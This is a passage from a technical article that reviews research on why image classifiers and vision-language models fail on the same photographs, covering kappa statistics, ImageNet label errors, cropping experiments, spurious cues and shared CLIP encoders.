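Kappa only partly corrects for accuracy, so it can be low even when the weaker of two models shares all of the better model's failures. Suppose one model is right on 95% of images and another on 75%, and the weaker model also misses every image the better one misses. They still disagree on 20% of the images. Observed agreement is 0.80 and expected agreement is 0.725, so kappa is 0.075 / 0.275, or about 0.27.

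Klein and colleagues make the dependence explicit by extending the copying interpretation of kappa to unequal accuracies. With *c* as the probability that one model copies the other, their general formula for right-or-wrong answers reduces to

κ = *c* × 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / [*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)],

where *p*₁ is the accuracy of the model that supplies the answers and *p*₂ that of the copier. The fraction equals 1 when the accuracies match. When they don't, the interpretation depends on who copies whom. Take accuracies of 90% and 75% and a kappa of 0.3. The weaker model would have to copy the stronger one half of the time to produce that value, but the stronger would have to copy the weaker only 24% of the time.

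Kappa is also noisy when the test set is small. Klein and colleagues estimate the noise by bootstrapping. They draw images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size, and then recalculate kappa. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the values as a confidence interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. They recommend at least 1,000 images and accuracies of about 75%, and no higher than 90%.

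The researchers applied the method to an earlier experiment that had ranked 52 models by how closely their errors on corrupted photographs matched people's. Every model's interval overlapped its neighbour's. In Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have ranked second in agreement with people. Many of the reported differences were therefore not statistically significant.

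People's errors still matched one another's better than any model's errors matched theirs. Part of this gap may come from accuracy, since people's accuracies were closer to each other's than to the models', and kappa can reach higher values when accuracies match. A later study, *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), also found low agreement on altered pictures. In it, 19 people and 58 models classified photographs with artificial distortions, such as mosaics and pasted stickers. The best models were at least as accurate as the best people on most distortions, yet kappa between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4.

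These problems have little effect on the comparisons between models on ImageNet. Human answers are scarce, but a model can classify all 50,000 photographs, so there is little sampling noise. Meding and colleagues' 13 variants also had similar accuracies, so their kappa of 0.7 is close to a copying probability of 70%. The figure of 0.793 is less precise because it comes from only 160 line drawings.

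### Why models with shared failures can still differ

A kappa of 0.7 leaves more room for disagreement than one might expect. Take two networks that each get 69.05% of ImageNet's validation photographs right:

| | Kappa of 0.7 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Only the first right | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| Only the second right | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| Both wrong | 24.5% | 9.6% |

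Each network gets about 3,200 photographs right that the other misses, even though they fail together far more often than chance predicts. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede and colleagues, 2024) found similar differences across large public collections of pretrained models. In arbitrary pairs, one model had learned information that the other lacked, and even the weaker model could have this advantage. This finding concerns the middle two rows of the table, and the studies of overlap concern the last row.

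Other differences between models appear only on unusual pictures. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained ResNet-50 many times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values, among other things. The resulting networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their accuracies differed much more on stress tests such as pixelated photographs, because training had left their behaviour on unusual pictures largely to chance.

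This result is about accuracy, which doesn't determine how many failures networks share. Suppose one network gets 20% of the pixelated photographs right and another gets 25%. The share of photographs that both get wrong must then be between 55% and 75%. So networks can differ in accuracy on stress tests and still share most of their failures.

Among more recent models, those that differ more in kind may share fewer failures on natural photographs. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared 13 models on 31,250 relabeled ImageNet validation photographs. Five were vision-language models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, which take images and text and answer in text. The rest were classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels and encoders such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. The ImageNet-trained classifiers tended to do well and badly on the same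 classes, and so did the encoders trained with text. The vision-language models' errors on individual images correlated only weakly with those of the other models.

Some of that weakness may come from how it was measured. Like kappa, the correlation that Kisel and colleagues used cannot reach 1 when two models differ in accuracy. Based on the published accuracies, its maximum is about 0.7 for GPT-4o and EVA-02, the best classifier, but only about 0.3 for EVA-02 and PaliGemma 2, the weakest vision-language model. Vision-language models can also score lower for reasons that have little to do with vision. When Kisel and colleagues gave LLaVA-OneVision the full list of 1,000 classes, 27% of its answers were not on the list. The version of GPT-4o that they tested, from August 2024, is also well behind current models.

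### Wrong labels among the missed photographs

Meding and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explain why every model misses certain photographs. Using cleanlab, a program that flags likely label errors, they found that such errors made up only a small part of these "impossible" photographs. They concluded that label errors amplify the pattern but don't cause it. They also cited an estimate that about 6% of the validation labels are wrong.

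Kisel and colleagues found more faults by having trained annotators go through the photographs again. The annotators covered 625 of the 1,000 classes, leaving out most wildlife other than dogs because it is so hard to identify. For each photograph they marked every object that belongs to an ImageNet class. The researchers then sorted the photographs by the number of new labels, with a plus sign if these included the original label and a minus sign if they did not:

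| Subset | New labels | Photographs | Share | EVA-02 accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S+ | One, the same as the original | 16,177 | 51.8% | 96.4% | 86.1% |
| S− | One, different from the original | 1,894 | 6.1% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| M+ | Several, including the original | 10,756 | 34.4% | 96.4% | 86.7% |
| M− | Several, without the original | 1,078 | 3.5% | 30.8% | 37.7% |
| N | None | 1,345 | 4.3% | not applicable | not applicable |

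The annotators rejected the original label in S−, M− and N, which together make up 13.8% of the photographs. These are not the same photographs as the 14.3% that all of Meding and colleagues' variants missed. Models trained on ImageNet often reproduce its faulty labels. Kisel and colleagues' figures imply that EVA-02 gave the rejected original label for about 61% of the photographs in S− and M−. A faulty label can therefore cause several models to be marked right on the same photograph, as well as marked wrong.

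By the same figures, EVA-02 made about 3,080 apparent mistakes under the original labels. About 38% were in S− and M−, where the annotators had rejected the original label. Only about 980, or 32%, were real errors, on photographs where the original label was valid and EVA-02 named none of the valid objects. In the remaining cases, EVA-02 named another object in the photograph, or the photograph showed nothing from ImageNet's list. Labeling faults are probably even more common among photographs that every model misses, since a bad label counts against all the models at once.

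Weasels are the clearest example. ImageNet has separate classes for weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets, and an expert found that more than half of the photographs labelled "weasel" showed something else. Under the original labels, 12 models of very different kinds recognised only 30% to 52% of the weasels. With the expert's labels, nine of them recognised at least 88%, and the other three recognised between 65% and 77%. Wrong labels therefore accounted for most of the models' apparent shared weakness on weasels, although the corrected class contains only about 26 photographs.

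The new labels were not perfect either. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to look again at all 2,972 photographs in S− and M−. This time the annotators saw four suggestions in random order, without their sources: the original label, the labels from the first pass, GPT-4o's answer and SigLIP 2's answer. GPT-4o's answers stayed the same, but because the labels changed, its measured accuracy rose from 34.37% to 55.20% on S− and from 34.32% to 55.19% on M−.

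When GPT-4o gave a valid answer that conflicted with the first-pass label, the annotators adopted it or added it to their own labels about half the time. In S−, they discarded the first-pass label entirely in 50.6% of these conflicts. But the annotators could see GPT-4o's answer, and a plausible suggestion could still have influenced them even though its source was hidden. The study had no second group of annotators working unaided, so it is hard to tell how much of the 21-point rise reflects better labels. It does show that one careful round of human labelling is not enough to determine which models were wrong on the disputed photographs.

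### Hard photographs and real failures

Some of the missed photographs are labelled correctly but are hard to classify. In a second experiment by Meding and colleagues, people without experience in machine learning looked at pairs of photographs, one trivial and one impossible, and guessed which was easier for a network. They were right 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so people can usually see a difference between impossible and trivial photographs. But they may still recognize what a photograph shows even when they judge it to be hard for a network.

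Viewing time offers a more direct test of whether a photograph is hard or mislabelled. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed people photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, and measured the shortest time that most people needed to recognise the object. If people give the official label only after a long look, the photograph is hard but its label is probably correct. If they still give a different answer after ten seconds, the label may be wrong, or the object may be impossible to make out or unfamiliar.

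Most photographs in both collections were easy for people. Models' accuracy dropped steeply on the ones that took people longer, while people given enough time still did well. Viewing time therefore matters when comparing models with people. Geirhos and colleagues allowed 200 milliseconds, which may be too short for the hardest pictures.

Some shared mistakes remain after these checks. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 photographs on which the top models of 2022 made mistakes that were obvious to people. Kisel and colleagues give a more recent example, a photograph originally labelled "sunglasses". New annotators kept that label and added "T-shirt" and "bubble". Of seven models, only EfficientNetV2 got it right. GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and SigLIP 2 labelled it "scuba diver", while DINOv3, EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02 labelled it "snorkel".

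## Experiments that isolate the causes

Six very different models mistook a pair of sunglasses for diving gear, but counting shared errors can't explain why. To find a cause, researchers change one thing and check whether the models' answers change. Some alter the picture, for example by cropping out the background, while others keep the pictures the same and change how the models learn.

### Zooming in

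A classifier usually shrinks a photograph and processes one square from the middle, so its input may contain very little of a small object. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested how many failures better framing could fix. They resized each picture to 36 sizes and cut squares from nine positions at each size, giving 324 versions. They counted the picture as solved if a classifier got any version right.

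Five of their six classifiers had learned from ImageNet, and the sixth was CLIP, which learned from captioned web pictures. The "best of 36" columns use only the 36 settings that helped most:

| Classifier | ImageNet-A, standard crop | Best of 36 | Best of 324 | ObjectNet, standard crop | Best of 36 | Best of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 31.4% | 42.2% | 14.2% | 49.2% | 59.7% |
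| VGG-16 | 2.7% | 46.7% | 58.3% | 28.3% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.4% | 47.5% | 58.9% | 27.6% | 63.1% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 55.7% | 66.7% | 36.2% | 69.6% | 76.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.6% | 68.4% | 78.0% | 30.9% | 70.3% | 79.3% |
| CLIP | 71.3% | 97.2% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 89.6% | 93.1% |
| Guessing a new class each time | 0.5% | 18.0% | 100% | 0.9% | 31.9% | 100% |

The results for 324 versions look impressive but prove little. ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so somebody who guessed a different class each time would always reach the right one. Real classifiers repeat themselves, which makes this a harsh comparison, but it does show how generous the scoring is. The results for 36 versions are better evidence, because every classifier clearly beats the guesser. (Taesiri and colleagues picked the 36 settings with the right answers in hand, which helps the classifiers a little, but probably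 not enough to explain the difference between 18% and 56%.)

The most convincing result comes from a test that gave each model only one attempt per picture. Enlarging each ImageNet-A photograph and keeping the middle raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. ResNet-50 had the most to gain, since Hendrycks and colleagues chose photographs that it misclassified. But ViT-B/32, which was not used to select the photographs, also improved, to 24.69%.

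These gains reflect a centre bias, in that the useful evidence tends to be in the middle of the picture. With ResNet-50, zooming in on the centre solved about 25 percentage points more of ImageNet-A than zooming in on the worst of the other eight positions. The difference was about 23 points on ObjectNet and only 1 to 5 points on the other collections. Taesiri and colleagues warn that a model could improve on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet just by learning to zoom in on the middle.

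Zooming in on the centre helped all five ImageNet-trained classifiers but not CLIP, which seems to need some background to recognise an object. So framing was a common cause of errors for five of the six models. But zooming in both enlarges the object and removes its surroundings, and this experiment doesn't show which change matters.

The team also looked for ordinary ImageNet photographs that classifiers got wrong at every zoom setting. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched either the original labels or a later, corrected set. All five ImageNet-trained classifiers failed at every setting on only 0.39% of the photographs, roughly 200. In some of these, the object was too dark, blurred or hidden to make out, and in others the labels left out some of the objects present. The rest showed an object in a rare form or pose, or contained something misleading, such as a shadow that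 looks like a staircase.

Meding and colleagues found a much higher figure, 11.5%, for photographs that nearly every model gets wrong. The two figures measure different things, because each photograph in the zoom experiment had 1,620 chances to be classified correctly. Five random guessers making 324 different guesses each would have missed only about 14% of the photographs. A security camera or a car has nobody to pick the crop that gives the right answer, so the 11.5% is more relevant to how models fail in use.

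Taesiri and colleagues then built a test set, ImageNet-Hard, from pictures that CLIP got wrong at all 324 settings. It contains 10,980 images from several collections, including sketches and artificially corrupted photographs, so not all of them are natural images. ImageNet-trained classifiers that take the standard 224 pixels a side scored between 7% and 19%. The best model tested, an EfficientNet that takes 800 pixels a side, reached 39%.

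As with ImageNet-A, the filter makes it hard to say how far the overlap exceeds chance. The team also estimates that 14.7% of the labels are faulty. Still, one comparison suggests that a model's design alone did not determine which pictures it missed. A version of the same CLIP model that takes larger images scored 2.0%, while OpenCLIP's separately trained model of the same design scored 15.6%.

### Cutting away the background

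In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds explained many ImageNet-A failures. They made heatmaps for 100 of the photographs to show which regions most influenced the answer. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, those regions did not overlap the object.

To test the idea, the team had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in every photograph. The volunteers dropped 127 photographs that showed objects of several classes or that they could not recognise even with the label. The team cropped the other 7,373 to the box and enlarged them to the usual input size. Accuracy improved for all six classifiers tested, rising from 0% to 25.17% for ResNet-50.

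Cropping removes the background but, like zooming, also makes the object bigger. To separate the two effects, the team gave ResNet-50 the cropped objects at roughly their original size, and it got 16.94% right. They attribute those 16.94 points mainly to the missing background and the remaining 8.23 points of cropping's gain to the larger size. ResNet-50 starts at zero only because of the filter, so almost any change to the pictures could raise its score, and the background's share is probably too high.

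An object detector can do the cropping without human help. The team built a detector on the ResNeXt-101 classifier, and it first locates regions that might contain objects. Accuracy rose from 7.43% to 22.31% at the same image size.

They then made ImageNet-A-Plus, a version of the test meant to show what remains once the background matters less. They removed photographs with very small objects, along with any that ResNet-50 could recognise after cropping. They trimmed the rest until the object filled about as much of the frame as it does in ordinary ImageNet photographs. This left 3,286 pictures. The table compares the full crop with the trimming for five of the classifiers:

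| Classifier | ImageNet-A | Cropped to the object | ImageNet-A-Plus photographs, untrimmed | ImageNet-A-Plus, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% | 5.2% | 13.4% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2% | 38.0% | 9.6% | 19.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% | 28.6% | 36.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% | 35.5% | 49.6% |

Cropping raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points for the four classifiers not used as the filter. This understates the effect of background, because the second round of filtering removed the images that ResNet-50 classified correctly once they were cropped. But background is clearly not the whole explanation, since even the best of the four classifiers still got half the cropped images wrong.

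Two trained volunteers correctly classified 79.5% and 76.7% of a sample of 600 trimmed pictures. Both missed the same 47 pictures, compared with about 29 if their errors had been independent. The classifiers also did worse on the pictures people missed, so some of the remaining overlap comes from pictures that are hard for both people and classifiers.

### The feeder without the hummingbird

Cropping shows that backgrounds can interfere, but it doesn't show that several networks have learned the same misleading cue. Researchers can test for that by showing the networks the cue without the object.

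Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (*Spurious Features Everywhere*, 2022) began with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, because its features are easier to interpret. They split its evidence for each class into components that correspond to recurring patterns in the training photographs. A researcher marked the main components that showed something other than the object. After a second person checked the list, it contained 322 misleading cues across 233 classes. One cue for the hummingbird class, for example, was a bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of that class's training photographs.

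The team next searched a collection of nine million photographs for ones that showed a cue without its object. For each of 100 cues, they kept 75 photographs that at least two of four classifiers had labeled as the missing object. Some showed bees on a feeder, which the classifiers labeled "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

The selection guarantees some shared failure, so the real test is how classifiers not used to choose the photographs perform. The team compared the "hummingbird" score that a classifier gives to real hummingbirds with the score it gives to feeders alone. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen hummingbird photograph gets the higher score. A classifier that ignores the feeder should have an AUC close to 1, and chance is 0.5. All 14 classifiers in the main comparison fell short, with average AUCs over the 100 cues between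 0.630 and 0.943, and 13 of them had played no part in the selection.

Two network designs, ConvNeXt-L and ViT-B, were tested with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the larger dataset that also helped on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-21K has separate classes for feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so networks pretrained on it should no longer rely on these to recognize hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. With pretraining, the average AUC rose from 0.803 to 0.910 for ConvNeXt-L and from 0.850 to 0.917 for ViT-B, closing about half of each network's gap to a perfect score. This is good evidence that the training images and their labels are part of the cause, though the extra images may have helped in other ways.

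Neuhaus and colleagues also tried to remove the cue from the networks' decisions. In the original ResNet-50, they cancelled whatever the feeder component added to the "hummingbird" score. In other networks, they found and cancelled the direction that rose and fell with that component across the training photographs. The AUC improved in all 12 classifiers that finished their training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

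This comes close to the ideal test for a shared reason, in which the same change corrects errors in several models. But two attack-resistant networks gained more than 0.11, while the other ten gained between 0.002 and 0.025. Either the cue mattered less to those ten or the matching direction captured only part of the cue.

### A watermark that suggests cartons

Some shortcuts arise by accident from how people collected the pictures. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many photographs of cartons in ImageNet's training set have Chinese writing across the middle, apparently the names of carton factories and their contacts. None of the carton photographs in the validation set have it. The team added a similar transparent watermark to every validation photograph and tested 19 models. The altered pictures are not natural images, but the models had learned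 the cue from real photographs.

Adding the watermark made all 19 models less accurate overall but better at recognising cartons. The improvement on cartons is clearer evidence that the models associate the watermark with cartons, because writing across a carton should not make it easier to recognise unless the models use the writing as a cue. The overall drop is harder to interpret, since a watermark can lower accuracy just by covering the object. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, while its average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6.

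Sorting the models by training data shows a clear difference:

| Training pictures | Models | Fall in overall accuracy, points | Rise in carton accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, including one repainted version | 11 | 3.5 to 26.7 | 22 to 52 |
| Larger outside collections | 8 | 3.1 to 7.9 | 8 to 24 |

Architecture mattered much less for the carton class. Among networks with ordinary supervised training on ImageNet, carton accuracy rose by 40 points for ResNet-50, 32 for a large RegNet (another convolutional design) and 34 for two sizes of vision transformer. It rose by only 18 points for a RegNet of the same design that was first trained on a billion Instagram pictures. That network also had a different training objective, so the pictures may not explain the whole difference.

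The results for CLIP are less certain. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs of cartons, so a rise of 12 percentage points means six photographs. If CLIP does use the watermark, changing the dataset did not remove the shortcut, perhaps because the new data contained similar watermarks. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found such watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a huge web collection used to train some versions of CLIP.

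Removing one shortcut can also make a network rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reproduced this with birds pasted onto photographs of land and water, where both the background and a watermark helped to predict the type of bird. Training against the background cue lowered accuracy on the group that tested the watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training against the watermark lowered accuracy on the background group from 91.9% to 86.2%. These figures are averages over five runs of one architecture, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Applying the same correction to several models might shift their shared errors from one kind of image to another.

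People may not notice some of these cues. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) filtered pictures until only a few spatial frequencies remained, which leaves traces of texture at certain scales. ResNet-50 could still recognise most pictures in classes such as "zebra", "airliner" and "container ship". It used shortcuts also found in the smaller ResNet-18, despite its greater capacity. Because the test used filtered pictures, it can't show how many errors these cues cause on ordinary photographs.

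### Unusual poses and other factors

Paid workers recruited online took the photographs of objects for ObjectNet, and the organisers controlled the backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Of the six classifiers in the zoom experiment, the five trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ordinary ImageNet, and CLIP scored 9 points lower.

ObjectNet changes several things at once, so the errors can't simply be attributed to the poses. Taesiri and colleagues argue that clutter is a major reason for the errors. In their experiment, zooming, which doesn't change the pose, let models classify many of the pictures correctly. The experiment doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss would remain if only the pose changed.

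Rotating a finished picture changes less, although it also tilts the background. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) found in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that a 90-degree turn cut the accuracy of attack-resistant networks by 50%. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three image generators into classifiers, and all three were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects. The generators also struggled to draw a rotated dog on request, so the weakness was not limited to classification.

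Another approach is to leave the photographs alone and record what is unusual about each one. Idrissi and colleagues did this for ImageNet's validation set in ImageNet-X (2022), with human labels for factors such as pose, background and lighting. To see which factors go with mistakes, they calculate an error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on photographs with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all photographs).

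Suppose a classifier misses 25% of all photographs and 40% of those with an unusual pose. Its error ratio for pose is 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6. Idrissi and colleagues found broadly the same pattern of difficult factors across architectures and training methods.

That is useful because the photographs are natural, but similar ratios do not prove that models fail on the same pictures. Two classifiers could each misclassify 40% of the photographs with unusual poses and share no more errors than chance predicts. Factors also often occur together, since a small object often has a lot of clutter around it. The ratio also depends on overall accuracy. Its maximum is 2 for a classifier that misclassifies half of all photographs and 10 for one that misclassifies a tenth.

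### Different data or a different design

The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues is the most direct comparison of training data and architecture. The team had noticed that very different models made similar errors, and suspected that any sufficiently flexible network would learn the same shortcuts from the same data. If so, changing the data should reduce the overlap in errors more than changing the network.

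They compared the usual ResNet-50 with four other networks. VGG-16 is a different convolutional design, and ViT-S is a small vision transformer. BagNet-9 is a deliberately limited network that works from tiny patches of the picture. The fourth was another ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which the photographs keep their content but take on the textures of paintings. The table gives error consistency (kappa) with the usual ResNet-50 on five kinds of picture:

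| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised pictures | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Changing the data lowered kappa more than switching to VGG-16 did on all five kinds of picture, although the difference was tiny for silhouettes. It also lowered kappa more than switching to a transformer did, with almost no difference for silhouettes. This supports the idea that networks fail on the same images partly because they learn the same cues from the same photographs.

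Architecture still matters if it is restrictive enough. On sketches and silhouettes, BagNet-9 shared fewer errors with ResNet-50 than the network trained on repainted pictures did. The claim that data matters more than architecture therefore applies to flexible networks, which include nearly all networks in common use.

Differences in accuracy could also explain some of the result. A network trained on stylised pictures has an advantage on stylised test pictures, and kappa can't get close to 1 when two networks' accuracies are far apart, so the 0.09 is probably the least trustworthy number in the table. Repainting is also an unusual way to change a dataset, because it keeps the same objects and scenes and mostly makes texture less reliable. The result is therefore better evidence about a shared texture cue than about what would happen if two companies collected different photographs.

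The same study compared 52 models, including some trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. On sketches, a few of the models trained on that much data made more humanlike errors than standard models did. But more data did not always have this effect. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures, was very accurate on altered images but still made errors unlike people's.

To find out why CLIP came out closer to people, the team had it relabel the 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures, then trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. The network was no more robust than with the original labels, so better labels were probably not responsible. CLIP's training method gave very poor results on altered pictures with a ResNet-50. The method seems to need the right architecture, so a single ingredient may not explain the difference.

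### Different training objectives

Self-supervised training replaces labels with a task based on the pictures themselves, such as recognising that two altered crops come from the same photograph. If labels caused networks to fail alike, networks trained this way should make different mistakes.

*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight self-supervised networks with 24 supervised ones. On cue-conflict pictures, edges and silhouettes, the self-supervised networks' errors were as similar to those of supervised networks as to those of other self-supervised networks. Neither group's errors looked much like people's.

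Most of this overlap therefore does not require the label-based objective. But all eight self-supervised networks were ResNet-50s that had learned from ImageNet photographs, and each needed a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels before it could classify images. The shared photographs are still a likely cause, as are the architecture and the final layer.

The networks' wrong answers sometimes depended on how they were trained. When the team added heavy noise to the pictures, the supervised ResNet-50 labelled almost all of them "knife", while the three self-supervised networks they examined tended towards "clock".

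The researchers later tested the objective more directly for SimCLR, one of the self-supervised methods. SimCLR networks had handled some kinds of noise unusually well, possibly because they learned without labels. The 2021 study compared them with supervised networks, supplied by another research group, that had been trained with the same random changes to the pictures. Those networks handled the noise just as well, so the advantage came from the changes to the pictures rather than the objective.

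Jaini, Clark and Geirhos departed further by classifying photographs with models trained to generate pictures. Two of these, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image that fits a text description. The diffusion classifier adds noise to a photograph, reconstructs it once for every class with prompts such as "a bad photo of a dog", and picks the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. The third model, Parti, directly gives the probability of a picture under each description.

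On cue-conflict pictures, the generators' errors were closer to people's, while ordinary classifiers' errors resembled one another's. This is the clearest case so far of a different training objective coinciding with different errors. Averaged over 17 kinds of altered picture, the generators' advantage was smaller, and only Imagen scored higher than CLIP. Kappa with people was 0.31 for Imagen, 0.28 for CLIP, 0.26 for Stable Diffusion, 0.23 for Parti and 0.21 for a standard ResNet-50.

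The generators also differed from the older classifiers in size, architecture and training data, so the objective may not be the reason. The noise used in training could explain some of the difference. When Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, with diffusion-style noise, the share of its decisions that followed shape over texture rose from 21% to 57%, and its kappa with people rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.24.

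Nearly all of these training comparisons used sketches, silhouettes or otherwise altered pictures, and the causes may matter more or less on natural photographs. Some evidence from natural images agrees with these comparisons, since changing the architecture made little difference to how much the errors of Meding and colleagues' ResNet-18 variants overlapped. In Kisel and colleagues' more recent comparison, vision-language models shared fewer errors with ImageNet classifiers, but the two groups differed in data, objective and architecture all at once.

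### Which causes each design can separate

Each design tests only some of the candidate causes:

| Design | Best-supported cause | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming and cropping | Small objects and distracting backgrounds | Whether networks are sensitive to these because of their data or their design |
| Photographs with only the cue | Shortcuts in shared training photographs | How much these shortcuts add to joint failure on ordinary pictures |
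| Added watermarks | The same, for one accidental cue | The effects of more data, larger models and new objectives |
| ObjectNet | Unfamiliar presentation of the object | Pose, viewpoint and clutter |
| Factor labels (ImageNet-X) | Factors that are hard for many designs | Factors that occur together |
| Repainted training pictures | Shared texture cues in the data | Shared errors and differences in accuracy |
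| Training without labels | Something other than the label-based objective | Shared photographs, a shared design and the final layer |
| Generators used as classifiers | Possibly the objective | Objective, data, size and architecture |

The evidence is strongest for shared training data as a cause, because experiments with cue-only photographs, watermarks and repainted training pictures all support it and have different weaknesses. None of these experiments swapped one pretrained part for another while holding everything else fixed, so they leave the effect of shared pretrained parts largely untested.

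## Natural images that defeat current vision-language models

Vision-language models are a good place to look for the effect of a shared pretrained component, because developers often build them around a vision encoder that somebody else trained. They also fail in ways that a classifier can't, such as naming everything in a photograph correctly but getting an easy question about it wrong.

### How products come to share a blind spot

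A typical vision-language model has three parts. The vision encoder turns the photograph into features, which are long lists of numbers. An adapter, usually a small network, converts the features into the form the language model takes as input. The language model then processes them with the user's question and writes the answer.

The language model never receives the pixels, so it can't recover a detail that the encoder left out. Any other product built on that encoder misses the same details, even if another company trained its language model on different text.

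*NaturalBench* (2024), a test of easy questions about photographs, lists results for 51 open models, 20 of which used the same encoder design, CLIP-L-14, and no other. These 20 include LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3-Vision and Molmo, which come from different developers. The results list no encoder for the four closed models, such as GPT-4o, so we can't tell from them whether those models share one.

### Pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses

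Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for pairs of pictures that CLIP fails to distinguish. They ran photographs through CLIP and through DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions. For each encoder, they compared the features of two pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction. They kept pairs that scored above 0.95 with CLIP but below 0.6 with DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs.

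The team picked 150 pairs of pictures and wrote 300 questions about the differences, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing would earn 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%.

Scores below chance are what a blind spot should produce. A model that can't tell two pictures apart will tend to give the same answer for both. One of those answers must be wrong, so the model earns nothing for the pair. (A model that says "yes" to everything would also score zero, whatever its encoder.)

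To find out whether the failures came from CLIP, the team used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint. They then compared how CLIP models and complete vision-language models performed on each pattern. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both built on CLIP-type encoders, had scores that correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because it rests on only nine points, one for each pattern. A coefficient of 0.7 from nine points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93. One pattern can also have a large effect on the result. For example, OpenAI's CLIP, at 224 pixels a side, scored 53.3% on colour and appearance and no more than 20% on any other pattern. The correlation also doesn't show whether models fail on the same pictures, since two models could both do poorly on orientation but get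 different pictures wrong.

Tong and colleagues also did something that the classifier studies had not, which was to swap the pretrained part and keep the rest of the recipe. They retrained LLaVA, an earlier version of LLaVA-1.5, with different mixtures of features:

| Features given to LLaVA | Pairs correct | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| A quarter CLIP, three quarters DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
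| DINOv2 only | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| Both, interleaved | 16.7% | 82.8 |

Adding DINOv2 features roughly tripled the score, so the encoder probably contributes to the failures. But the team had chosen pairs that DINOv2 separates and CLIP does not, which gives DINOv2 an advantage. All four scores are still below 25%, and a model can move from 5.5% towards 25% just by varying its answers more, without getting better at telling the pictures apart.

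LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7% with CLIP alone and 28.0% with interleaved features. Its improved training therefore affected the score more than any of the swaps did, although 24.7% is no better than guessing.

### NaturalBench and its groups of four

The questions in *NaturalBench* came from a different kind of confusion. Its developers took photographs and captions from an existing collection, Flickr30K, and used CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, to score how well each caption fitted each photograph. Write *S*(*i*, *t*) for the score of image *i* with caption *t*. A pair of photographs with their captions counted as mismatched if

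max[*S*(*i*₀, *t*₁), *S*(*i*₁, *t*₀)] > min[*S*(*i*₀, *t*₀), *S*(*i*₁, *t*₁)],

meaning that at least one wrong combination scored higher than one of the right ones.

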